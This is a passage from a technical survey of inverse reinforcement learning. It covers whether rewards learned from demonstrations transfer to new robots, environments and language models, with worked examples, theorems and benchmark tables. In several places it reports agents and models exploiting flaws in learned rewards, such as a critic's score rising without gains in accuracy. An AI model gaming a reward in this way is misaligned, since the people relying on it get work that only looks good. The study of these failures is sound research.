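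Two larger tests used a maze and a four-legged robot. In the maze, the wall moved to block the old route, and only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Action-dependent rewards drew agents back to the old route. The robot had two of its legs shrunk and disabled. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −58.8. New agents trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3 by turning to face forwards and crawling on the hind legs, a gait that the demonstrations never showed. Agents trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward still taught the task, but agents trained on it scored less than half as much. A longer training run would help to show how much of that gap came from bad guidance by the learned reward.

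### When a state-only reward is enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior equals the true reward up to a constant under two conditions. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and chains of links must connect all the states in the environment where the expert acted. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step.

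A ring of cells shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the ring has an even number of cells and the robot must move to a neighbouring cell at every step. Each move takes it from an even cell to an odd one or back, so no link connects the two groups. Now add 1 to the reward of every even cell and subtract 0.9 from every odd one. With γ = 0.9, a run that starts on an even cell gains

1 − 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.6561 + 0.6561 − … = 1

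whatever the robot does, and a run that starts on an odd cell gains 0. Demonstrations on the ring can't reveal the change. If a new robot is able to stand still, however, it can park on an even cell and collect an extra 1 per step forever, worth 10.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simpler condition for discounts close to 1. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert acts. They argue that a state-only reward transfers to any dynamics if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that disappointing transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm, not from AIRL. But when the expert can get from any cell of the ring to any other, the ring also meets the condition and its reward still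 fails to transfer, so the reward can be the cause of the failure even when the condition holds.

Their practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to fit the reward with an on-policy algorithm, for stability, and train the new agent with an off-policy one, which learns more from each step of experience. They report significantly better transfer when they do this. Changing the new agent's algorithm is also a variant of the longer-training test. If a second algorithm gets a much higher true return from the same frozen reward, the first agent failed at least partly because it learned poorly.

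Restricting the reward to states means it can be fitted from recordings of the states an expert visited, without the actions, as *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) points out. The restriction can also lower performance. On the half-cheetah, with no change of conditions, Fu and colleagues' original agents scored 1,839.8 with an action-dependent reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The half-cheetah's true reward includes a penalty for large actions, which a function of the state can't express directly, although this may not explain the whole gap. If the true reward depends on effort, fuel or force, the restriction removes part of what the user wanted to learn.

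### New objects

A more ambitious use is to fit a reward on some objects and train robots with it on others. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, did this for three families of robot-arm tasks. They divide each task into stages, such as grasping an object, bringing it to its goal and holding it still, and write a yes-or-no test for each stage. For every stage k, they train a classifier D_k to separate runs that got past the stage from runs that didn't. The reward for arriving in state s′ during stage k is

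R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k(s′)).

The difference between success and failure doesn't shrink as the agent improves, unlike the difference between agent and expert in adversarial imitation. The tanh function keeps the learned part of the reward between −⅓ and ⅓, so no classifier error can give an earlier stage a higher reward than a later one on any single step. This preserves the best policy only if runs continue after success. If a run ends at success, the agent receives a single final reward of 3, whereas staying in stage 2 forever has a return of at least 1.67/(1 − 0.8) = 8.3 at the discount of 0.8 used in the experiments.

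Mu and colleagues fitted rewards on 74 objects to pick up, 10 faucets and 4 cabinet doors, then trained new agents on about 1,600 other objects, 50 other faucets and 6 other doors. On the pick-up and faucet tasks, the new agents did about as well as agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards. The benchmark's designers took over a month to write the reward for the doors, which has more than 20 adjustable numbers. For the same task, Mu and colleagues' method, DrS, needed two yes-or-no tests in addition to the existing success signal.

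Transfer depended on parts of the method that two simpler versions left out. One combined the stage tests with a reward from adversarial imitation, and the other separated success from failure without using stages. Both reached about the same success rate as the full method during fitting, but neither reward could train new agents on the new objects. A reward fitted only to a fixed set of recorded runs also produced no successes.

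DrS is weak evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations alone. Its stage tests are part of the true task and still work on the new objects, so the learned part of the reward only has to guide the agent within each stage. This is sensible for anyone who can write such tests, because most of the guidance toward the goal then comes from a signal that doesn't have to be learned.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

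If the reward may depend on actions, a reward learned from data in only one environment is not generally guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove this for a wide class of models of the expert, even when the old and new dynamics differ in just one state. One solution is to observe the same expert in several environments, since a shaping term that cancels under one set of dynamics usually won't cancel under another.

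The environments have to differ in ways that matter to the expert. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, which we can picture as rooms A and B. The true reward is 1 for each step in B. In the first environment, chance alone decides which room comes next. In the second, one action in room A has a tiny effect on the odds. With perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, these two environments would identify the reward up to a constant. But the expert has almost no influence on the next room in either, so a reward with the opposite sign explains a realistic set of demonstrations almost as well. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there is worth 10, while an agent that follows the reversed reward leaves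 whenever it can and gets about 5.3.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses the environments. It suits situations where rearranging the environment is cheap and demonstrations are expensive, such as a robotics lab that can change an object's weight or friction in minutes but needs a skilled operator for every run. The theory makes these assumptions:

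- The true reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- The expert acts nearly optimally, with a known amount of randomness.
- The learner picks from a finite list of environments, all small enough to solve exactly.

The method first goes through the list in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward. For each later demonstration, it selects the environment where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward still uncertain. For example, if the uncertain part is how much the reward penalizes rough ground, it selects an environment where the expert must choose between a short rough route and a long smooth one.

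After N demonstrations, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most about

d⋆ d_U / N,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d_U counts the independent ways of changing the reward that would alter the expert's behaviour somewhere on the list, and d⋆ is a similar count adjusted for noise. The bound requires that the first phase uses no more than half of the demonstrations and that the learner doesn't collect too many in one environment before choosing again. A longer list lengthens the first phase but doesn't otherwise raise the bound. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, but a better list can. If the assumed amount of randomness is wrong, that adds a further error which more demonstrations can't remove either.

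Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner a list of 10 environments and 100 demonstrations, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In one set of lists, all the environments differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the other, some were near-duplicates and others unusual.

| Method | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
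|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

On the evenly different lists, almost all the benefit came from using several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered on the uneven lists, where taking turns wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. With data from a single environment (the last two rows), a learned reward did worse than copying the expert's actions, even though transfer is the usual reason for learning a reward.

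The first phase, which the proof needs, was unnecessary here and in a test with 100 small mazes and three possible goals. In that test, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100 demonstrations. With the first phase, active choice needed about 60.

The method often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. This is harder to learn from successful demonstrations, because an expert heading for a goal behaves the same whether the cells along the way carry no reward or a shaping term that cancels out.

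## Judging the reward when the true one is unknown

Most of the tests so far use the true reward to score behaviour. Outside a benchmark, the user has only the demonstrations, the learned reward, any agents trained on it, and people who can recognise bad behaviour. How much the demonstrations reveal about the true reward depends on whether the fitting procedure uses a correct model of the demonstrator.

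### Misreading the demonstrator

IRL infers what people want from what they do, so it needs a model of how people's goals lead to their actions. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe ways an error in that model produces a wrong reward.

The model may be wrong about what the person could do. If it includes an option the person didn't have, it treats their failure to take that option as a preference. In the stopping example, someone who didn't know about the barrier would conclude that the expert dislikes position 5. That conclusion is correct, but the demonstrations would look the same if position 5 were worth 50.

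The model may also be wrong about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the model assumes they knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk instead of a drink. The person may also have known more than the data contain, as when a doctor acts on a symptom that nobody recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that good decisions can then look like mistakes. They search for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for the apparent mistakes.

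Long plans cause a different problem: choosing the model that best predicts behavior could select the wrong reward. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors elsewhere could predict fewer days correctly.

### How assumed randomness flattens a reward

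Most IRL methods allow for the expert's mistakes by assuming that the expert acts partly at random. Suppose the expert repeatedly chooses between two options, and the model assigns the better one a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the gap between their rewards and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If the expert picks the same option nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is log 9/β, or about 2.2/β.

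A wrong β then multiplies every gap by the same number, which doesn't change the best policy. Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But they assume that the learner has the expert's exact policy and can make the reward arbitrarily large. In practice, fitting usually penalises large rewards. The table shows the best-fitting gap with a penalty of Δ²/2 when the expert picks the same option 90% of the time.

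| Assumed β | No penalty | Penalty, 1,000 choices | Penalty, 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 12.4 | 0.39 |

With β at 0.1, the gap fitted to 1,000 choices is about 32 times as large as the gap fitted to 10, although the expert was equally consistent in both cases. The penalty flattens the reward where there are only 10 choices, as if most of the pattern in them were due to chance. A new agent that has to trade off the two preferences will almost ignore the one the expert rarely had the opportunity to show.

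The same thing can happen when the procedure itself estimates the randomness. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. A rational agent in their model would do it on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting, the fitted model assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the task's reward returns almost to where it started. A second model, which also allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight), never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

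Assuming too little randomness is also risky. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that if the expert makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if the expert picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative, that choice has a probability of 0.27 under the true reward when β is 1, but only 0.00005 when β is 10. Fitting the reward at several values of β therefore makes sense. If a region is flat only at the low values, the flatness comes from the noise assumption.

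### How much a small error in the model matters

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still lead to a very wrong inferred reward. In their construction, the person is strongly attracted to tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the dataset. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, but every recorded action falls inside one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

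Their optimistic result limits the error in the reward's parameters θ:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is the least curvature of the log-likelihood, where curvature measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. No model predicts a person better than their own policy does, so with unlimited data, the average log-likelihood of the fitted parameters exceeds that of the true ones by at most D. Because the curvature is at least c, the squared distance between the fitted and true parameters is at most 2D/c.

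Hong and colleagues tested this in gridworlds where the demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. They also used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and collected demonstrations from 10 people. These people tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In every test, the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's real policy. But each test had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad.

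Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the learned reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward.

For example, suppose an agent can go straight to a goal for a reward of 1 or take a two-step detour for a reward of 0, and the expert goes straight. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 could return a reward of 1 for going straight, 900 for the first step of the detour and −1,000 for the second. At that discount, the detour is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so this reward fits the expert's behavior as well as the true one does. If the expert's real discount is 0.89 and a new agent uses that discount with the learned reward, the detour is worth 900 − 890 = 10, so the agent takes the detour.

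They prove the same for errors in the assumed dynamics. In their example, when a robot on a slippery grid tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it. Using a reward that depends only on the current state, like AIRL's g, rules out this particular ambiguity.

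The two papers rest on different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues' optimistic result | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Parameters with a unique best fit | Any function of state, action and next state |
| Measure of error | Distance between parameters | STARC distance, which compares how rewards rank policies |
| Guarantee | On average over datasets | In the worst case over rewards |

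In the detour example, increasing the 900 and the 1,000 in proportion doesn't change the fit, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' limit is infinite. Villin and colleagues explain that no number of demonstrations in the same environment can determine the reward along a direction with zero curvature. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside, so their result is relevant to a reward with a few parameters that all affect the demonstrated choices, but gives little assurance about a flexible network. A user can find out which case applies by changing the fitted reward in various directions and checking whether the likelihood falls.

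Limiting the reward's size or steepness helps here. If no reward in the detour example can exceed 10 in size, the same error of 0.01 in the discount changes the detour's value by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must satisfy the restriction too.

### The learned reward as evidence

One response to these doubts is to treat the reward as evidence about the objective rather than as the objective itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for rewards written by people. An engineer writes a reward with a particular training environment in mind, so it is good evidence about what the engineer wants there but poor evidence about anything that environment lacks.

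They assume that the true reward of a run is w·φ, a weighted sum of its features, and that the engineer writes down other weights w̃, the *proxy*. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. The probability that the engineer chose this proxy is then proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), so proxies that lead to good behaviour are more likely. Bayes' rule turns this around:

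P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the engineer could have written.

Suppose one of the features is lava and the training environment has none. The lava feature is then zero under every proxy, so the weight on lava cancels out of the fraction. If the weights are independent under the prior, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. Even if the proxy gives lava a weight of exactly zero, that number has no effect on the inference.

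Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled possible true weights from this distribution and planned for the worst of them. In test maps with 5% lava, their robots entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. This also worked when the robots received only 50 raw sensor readings and had no feature for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target. The classifier could label lava as a target, which led the literal robots into it. It also made the inference less accurate, because the method fits a reward that is linear in the readings to behaviour that was planned from the labels, and the labels are a non-linear function of the readings.

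The method needs some care when the proxy reward was learned from demonstrations. One of its approximations computes how an agent would behave under the proxy, treats this behaviour as an expert's, and runs IRL on it. Someone who still has the original demonstrations can infer a distribution over rewards from them directly, so reconstructing them this way adds nothing. The method is more useful when the reward is frozen and its data are gone, or when someone has watched an agent trained on the reward and approved of its behaviour, because that approval is new evidence.

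### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Even when several rewards are plausible, the agent needs a single policy. In the stopping example, suppose the barrier is gone, position 4 is worth 10, and position 5 could equally well be worth −20, 0 or 45.

- **Any one reward.** This is what most IRL methods use. Whether the agent stops at position 4 or 5 depends on which of the three the fitting procedure happens to return.
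- **The worst case.** The lowest possible reward is 10 at position 4 and −20 at position 5, so a cautious agent stops at 4. If position 5 is really worth 45, this costs 35. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.
- **The average.** Position 5 is worth 8.3 on average, so the agent stops at 4.

The worst case also depends on what the user measures. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes methods that minimise the largest possible regret instead of maximising the lowest possible reward. Here, the largest possible regret is 35 for stopping at 4 and 30 for stopping at 5, so these methods would choose 5 if they had to pick a single position.

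Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every value in a candidate reward doesn't change which behaviour is best under it. The example fixes position 4 at 10. If we instead fix position 5 at 0, position 4 is worth 30, 10 or −35, so its worst case is below 0 and the "cautious" agent goes to 5. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best reference was the average behaviour in the training environment. For a reward learned from demonstrations, the expert's behaviour is a natural choice.

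Averaging is simpler because, as both papers note, maximising the average return is the same as maximising the return of the average reward. But this means the agent ignores uncertainty. If the possible values of position 5 were −1,000 and 1,022, their average would be 11 and the agent would go there.

Lazzati and Metelli worked out the average reward, or *centroid*, under a prior designed to favour no policy over another. For an expert who always acts optimally, this average is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in states the expert visited. In states the expert didn't visit, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions, so the average is flat there.

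This reward reproduces the expert's performance in the original environment if the task never ends. If docking ends the run in the corridor, driving straight to the dock has a return of about 3.4 under the centroid, while driving to the fourth cell and then shuttling between it and the third forever has a return of about 6.2. In a changed environment, the agent tends to repeat the expert's actions. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction controls, their agents still favoured the expert's commands, which now had the opposite effect. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to stay close to the demonstrations, but it doesn't recover the expert's goal.

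### Checks without a true reward

Four checks are possible without the true reward. The table applies them to the blurred reward and the ramp from the stopping example.

| Check | Blurred reward | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | Fails: predicts position 4 under 2% of the time | Passes: predicts position 4 about 95% of the time |
| People judge a new agent, barrier up | Fails: agent stops at 3 | Passes: agent stops at 4 |
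| People judge a new agent, barrier down | Fails: agent stops at 3 | Fails: agent stops at 5 |
| Refits with the same settings agree | Passes | Passes |
| Runs past the hazard score lower | Passes: −12.5 at position 5, 1.5 at 4 | Fails: 12 at position 5, 9 at 4 |

Held-out demonstrations test only choices the expert faced, and a wrong model of the expert may predict those well. An average score can also hide errors on the decisions that matter, as in the example of the 99 boring days. Scoring those decisions separately is better, for example by looking only at moments when the expert gave up an immediate benefit.

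Human comparison can test behaviour the expert never showed. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward agrees with a person's rankings of runs:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 to 1. If the person and the reward agree on eight pairs out of ten and there are no ties, it is 0.6. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula for simple choices between two runs. Potential shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the runs start from the same distribution of states and don't end early. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the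 score raised their success rate in choosing rewards that trained good agents by 41%.

The choice of runs matters more than the formula. The set should include runs by newly trained agents, because training pushes agents toward behavior that the learned reward scores too highly. If people clearly prefer the expert's run to an agent's run with a higher learned return, the reward ranks the two wrongly. But people can only judge what they can see, so they may miss a worn motor or a consequence that appears after the recording ends.

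Comparing independently fitted rewards is a weak test if the fits differ only in their random seeds, since they all share the same assumptions. Varying the discount, the assumed randomness and the smoothness penalty as well makes the test more informative. One way to compare the fits is to train an agent on each reward and score it under all the others. If an agent beats the expert under its own reward but loses to the expert under most of the others, its apparent improvement depends on that one fit. Agreement among the fits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

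The last check uses hazards the user already knows about. The user builds pairs of runs in a simulator, or edits recordings, so that one run stops just short of the hazard and the other goes just past it. Both runs should start in the same state, and the user should compare their total returns, because harmless shaping can make a single bad state look attractive. The check needs no new training and would have exposed the ramp immediately.

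A reward that is low everywhere outside the data would pass every such test even if it contained no information about hazards. The user should therefore also build runs through unfamiliar but harmless states, such as a floor of a different colour, and check that the reward penalises them less than the hazardous ones. These tests still cover only hazards that somebody thought of. The engineer in the lava example forgot that lava might exist, so would not have tested for it.

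## Rewards recovered from demonstrations in language models

Language models are a useful test case because they can be given maths problems, whose answers can be checked. An experimenter can fit a reward to expert solutions, train a model on that reward, and then score the model by a true reward. A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the state. A run ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit.

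In language models, the dynamics never change, so conditions change only through new questions or a different model. Every token lengthens the text, so the model can't return to an earlier state and collect the same bonus twice. But the demonstrations' coverage is much worse than in robotics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹¹ different answers of 100 tokens. A typical dataset contains one answer per prompt.

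Their survey treats that answer as a choice. The expert gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is a default model and β sets how closely the expert sticks to it. Zeng and colleagues note that this assumes complete knowledge of the answers the expert could have chosen.

### Fine-tuning as reward learning

The usual way to train on demonstrations is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of each expert token given the text before it. This looks like plain copying, but in *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues argue that it also learns a reward. They start from IQ-Learn, which derives its reward from a fitted network Q. Without discounting or a penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises the average over demonstrations of

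Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀),

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all tokens a. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) at every step turns this into the sum of Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ), because the other V terms cancel and V is zero at the end. If the model picks tokens with probability proportional to exp Q, then Q(s,a) − V(s) is the log-probability of token a. The sum is therefore the log-probability of the expert's whole answer, which is what SFT maximises.

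The same definitions give

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

so the model's log-probability is a reward plus a potential difference. Li and colleagues call r the task reward. But r is only the reward under which the fine-tuned model is already optimal, counting a bonus for randomising. It matches the user's true reward only if the fine-tuned model behaves like an ideal expert, which is the thing a user would want to check.

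They also prove that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. This proof requires a penalty that grows with the size of the reward, but the link to SFT holds only without one, so the two results don't apply to the same procedure.

Other papers describe the same training using different rewards. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats SFT as reinforcement learning in which every expert token gets a constant credit of 1. *GFT* (2026) rewrites it as reinforcement learning on the model's own answers with a sparse reward. All three descriptions fit the same loss function, so the algebra alone is weak evidence that SFT leaves a useful reward in the model. Training on that reward provides better evidence.

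### What a reward computed from a policy can add

Suppose we use the fine-tuned model's log-probability as the reward. With the bonus for randomising, the best policy is the fine-tuned model itself. Without it, the best policy is to always write the most probable answer. Training on this reward can make the model more consistent, but it can't introduce a preference the model lacks.

It also favours short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive and each extra token lowers the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline:

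r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability doubled in the second half of training gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69.

They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, froze this reward, and then trained the models further on the same prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers given after this further training to those given before it in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and test set. Without the baseline, the figure was 40% to 51%.

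The gain over SFT therefore depends on the subtraction, which the link to IQ-Learn doesn't justify. If both copies contained the same task reward plus different potentials, subtracting one from the other would cancel the task reward and leave only shaping. The useful signal must come from what changed in the second half of fine-tuning, which can't be recovered from the final model alone.

An example with three possible answers shows what this reward encourages, with training strength defined as in the stopping example.

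| Answer | Halfway | Fine-tuned | Reward | After training, strength 1 | After training, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.41 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

The fine-tuned model prefers A, but the reward is highest for C because fine-tuning raised C's probability by the largest factor. Training strongly on this reward makes C the usual answer. Like the ramp, the reward extends a trend past the data, which helps if fine-tuning was moving towards better answers and stopped too early, and hurts if C is a quirk of the demonstrations.

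This experiment tests a weak form of the second of the four claims for a surrogate, that the reward can train a new agent in the original conditions. The reward was frozen, but the agent started as the model the reward came from. The experiment also had no checkable answers. Removing the bias towards short answers could produce longer ones, which an AI judge may favour.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing measurements. Its baseline is the model before any fine-tuning, and it trains on prompts from outside the demonstrations, which makes this a weak test of the third claim, about changed conditions. Mistral 7B's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but only from 9.0% to 12.5% after correcting for length. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, barely changed, from 46.5% to 46.9%. Llama 3 8B's score for following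 instructions rose from 28% to 41%, while its accuracy on graduate-level science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning, fell from 26% to 18%. The reward seems to have improved how the models respond more than how often they are right.

### The same reward per token or at the end

Li and colleagues also trained models with the same baseline-relative reward given all at once at the end of the answer. Every answer gets the same total either way, so the best policies are identical.

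The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the probability of each token in proportion to the reward that follows it. If the reward arrives at the end, a token also gets credit for earlier tokens, which it couldn't have influenced. In the basic algorithm this extra credit averages out, so it adds noise without changing the expected update. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of smoothing over time. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned model, averaged over three test sets.

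| Model | Paid at the end | Paid per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.7% | 64.1% |

For three of the models, spreading the reward over the answer adds only 1 to 3 points, and most of the gain over SFT remains without it. For Mistral, spreading the reward gives a clear gain over SFT, while giving it only at the end of the answer gives a slight loss. All the models used the same training settings, so the end-of-answer version might have worked for Mistral with settings chosen for that model. Smoothing over time seems to help here, but what the reward contains usually matters more.

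### A classifier for expert reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning in a method called R-AIRL. As in AIRL, the reward comes from a classifier, here called the critic, that trains alongside the model. One version of the critic scores only the last token, another every fifteenth, and a third every token. The versions differ in how the critic learns, but all three average the scores into one number per answer and give every token the same credit.

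The critic's positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's own solutions that reach the expert's final answer. Its negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberately added errors. Wherever the expert is right, matching the expert's final answer is the same as being correct, so the labels contain most of the true reward, even though the researchers describe this as learning without a verifier.

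In an ablation on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained model solved 31% of the problems when the critic only had to separate expert text from model text, and 56% when answer matching was used. Answer matching also raised the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding deliberate errors raised it to 0.54. Without answer matching, the critic had apparently learned mostly style.

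The main experiments used three models on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (which covers many academic subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). The table gives accuracy averaged over the models.

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| Critic, last token | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Critic, every 15th token | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| Critic, every token | 64.2% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
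| True reward | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

Training on the last-token critic beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was large only on GSM8K. Training on the true reward, which arrives once per answer, beat every version of the learned reward in all nine. More detailed feedback from the critic usually made results worse. Fanconi and colleagues think this is because judging every token amplifies the critic's mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, most often with critics that gave more detailed feedback.

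Even these scores are somewhat optimistic for a user without the true reward, because the researchers used accuracy on validation questions to choose which saved copy of each model to test.

They also measured how often the critic scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. The rates ranged from 60% to 87% but didn't predict how well training would go. For Llama 3.1 8B on MedReason, all three critics scored between 82% and 86%, yet training on them gave lower accuracy than SFT. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, the last-token critic scored 70% and the every-token critic 71%, but the models trained on them solved 86% and 38% of the problems, respectively. As with the error-regret mismatch, an average over ordinary answers can leave out the answers that training steers the model toward.

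The critic is more reliable for *reranking*, or sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Reranking only selects among answers the model already gives, so it exploits the critic's errors less than training does. With 16 samples, reranking beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings.

A majority vote among the answers, which needs no reward, is a stronger baseline. With the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, the last-token critic added 6.0 points when choosing between two answers, while voting added 0.3. With 16 answers, the critic added 11.3 points, voting added 15.6, and a vote weighted by the reward added 16.4. Choosing by the model's own log-probability added 0.8, which fits the argument that a reward computed from the policy alone contributes little.

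The training results test only the first claim, that the reward works for the agent trained alongside it. Reranking gives some evidence for the third claim, because critics trained on one dataset improved the choice of answers on the other two, even though a different model had written the answers. But nobody trained a new model on these frozen critics, and the results above show that a critic can rank answers well and still be a poor reward for training.

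The critics can also locate mistakes. When the researchers changed a number or an operator in a correct solution, the largest drop in the every-token reward was within seven tokens of the change in 55% to 81% of cases, compared with about 32% by chance. But this is an easy test, because the critics' training included deliberate errors of the same kinds.

### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives a critic two answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the model. The critic reasons in writing, then picks the answer it believes is the expert's or declares a tie. In the maths experiments, it gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. The model gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The model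 therefore gets a higher reward when the critic mistakes a wrong answer for the expert's than when it matches the expert and the critic declares a tie. One language model plays both roles and trains on both at once.

The experiments used Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath, a broad collection of maths problems. The last column gives the improvement over the untrained model from training on the learned reward, as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward.

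| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT | Learned reward | True reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
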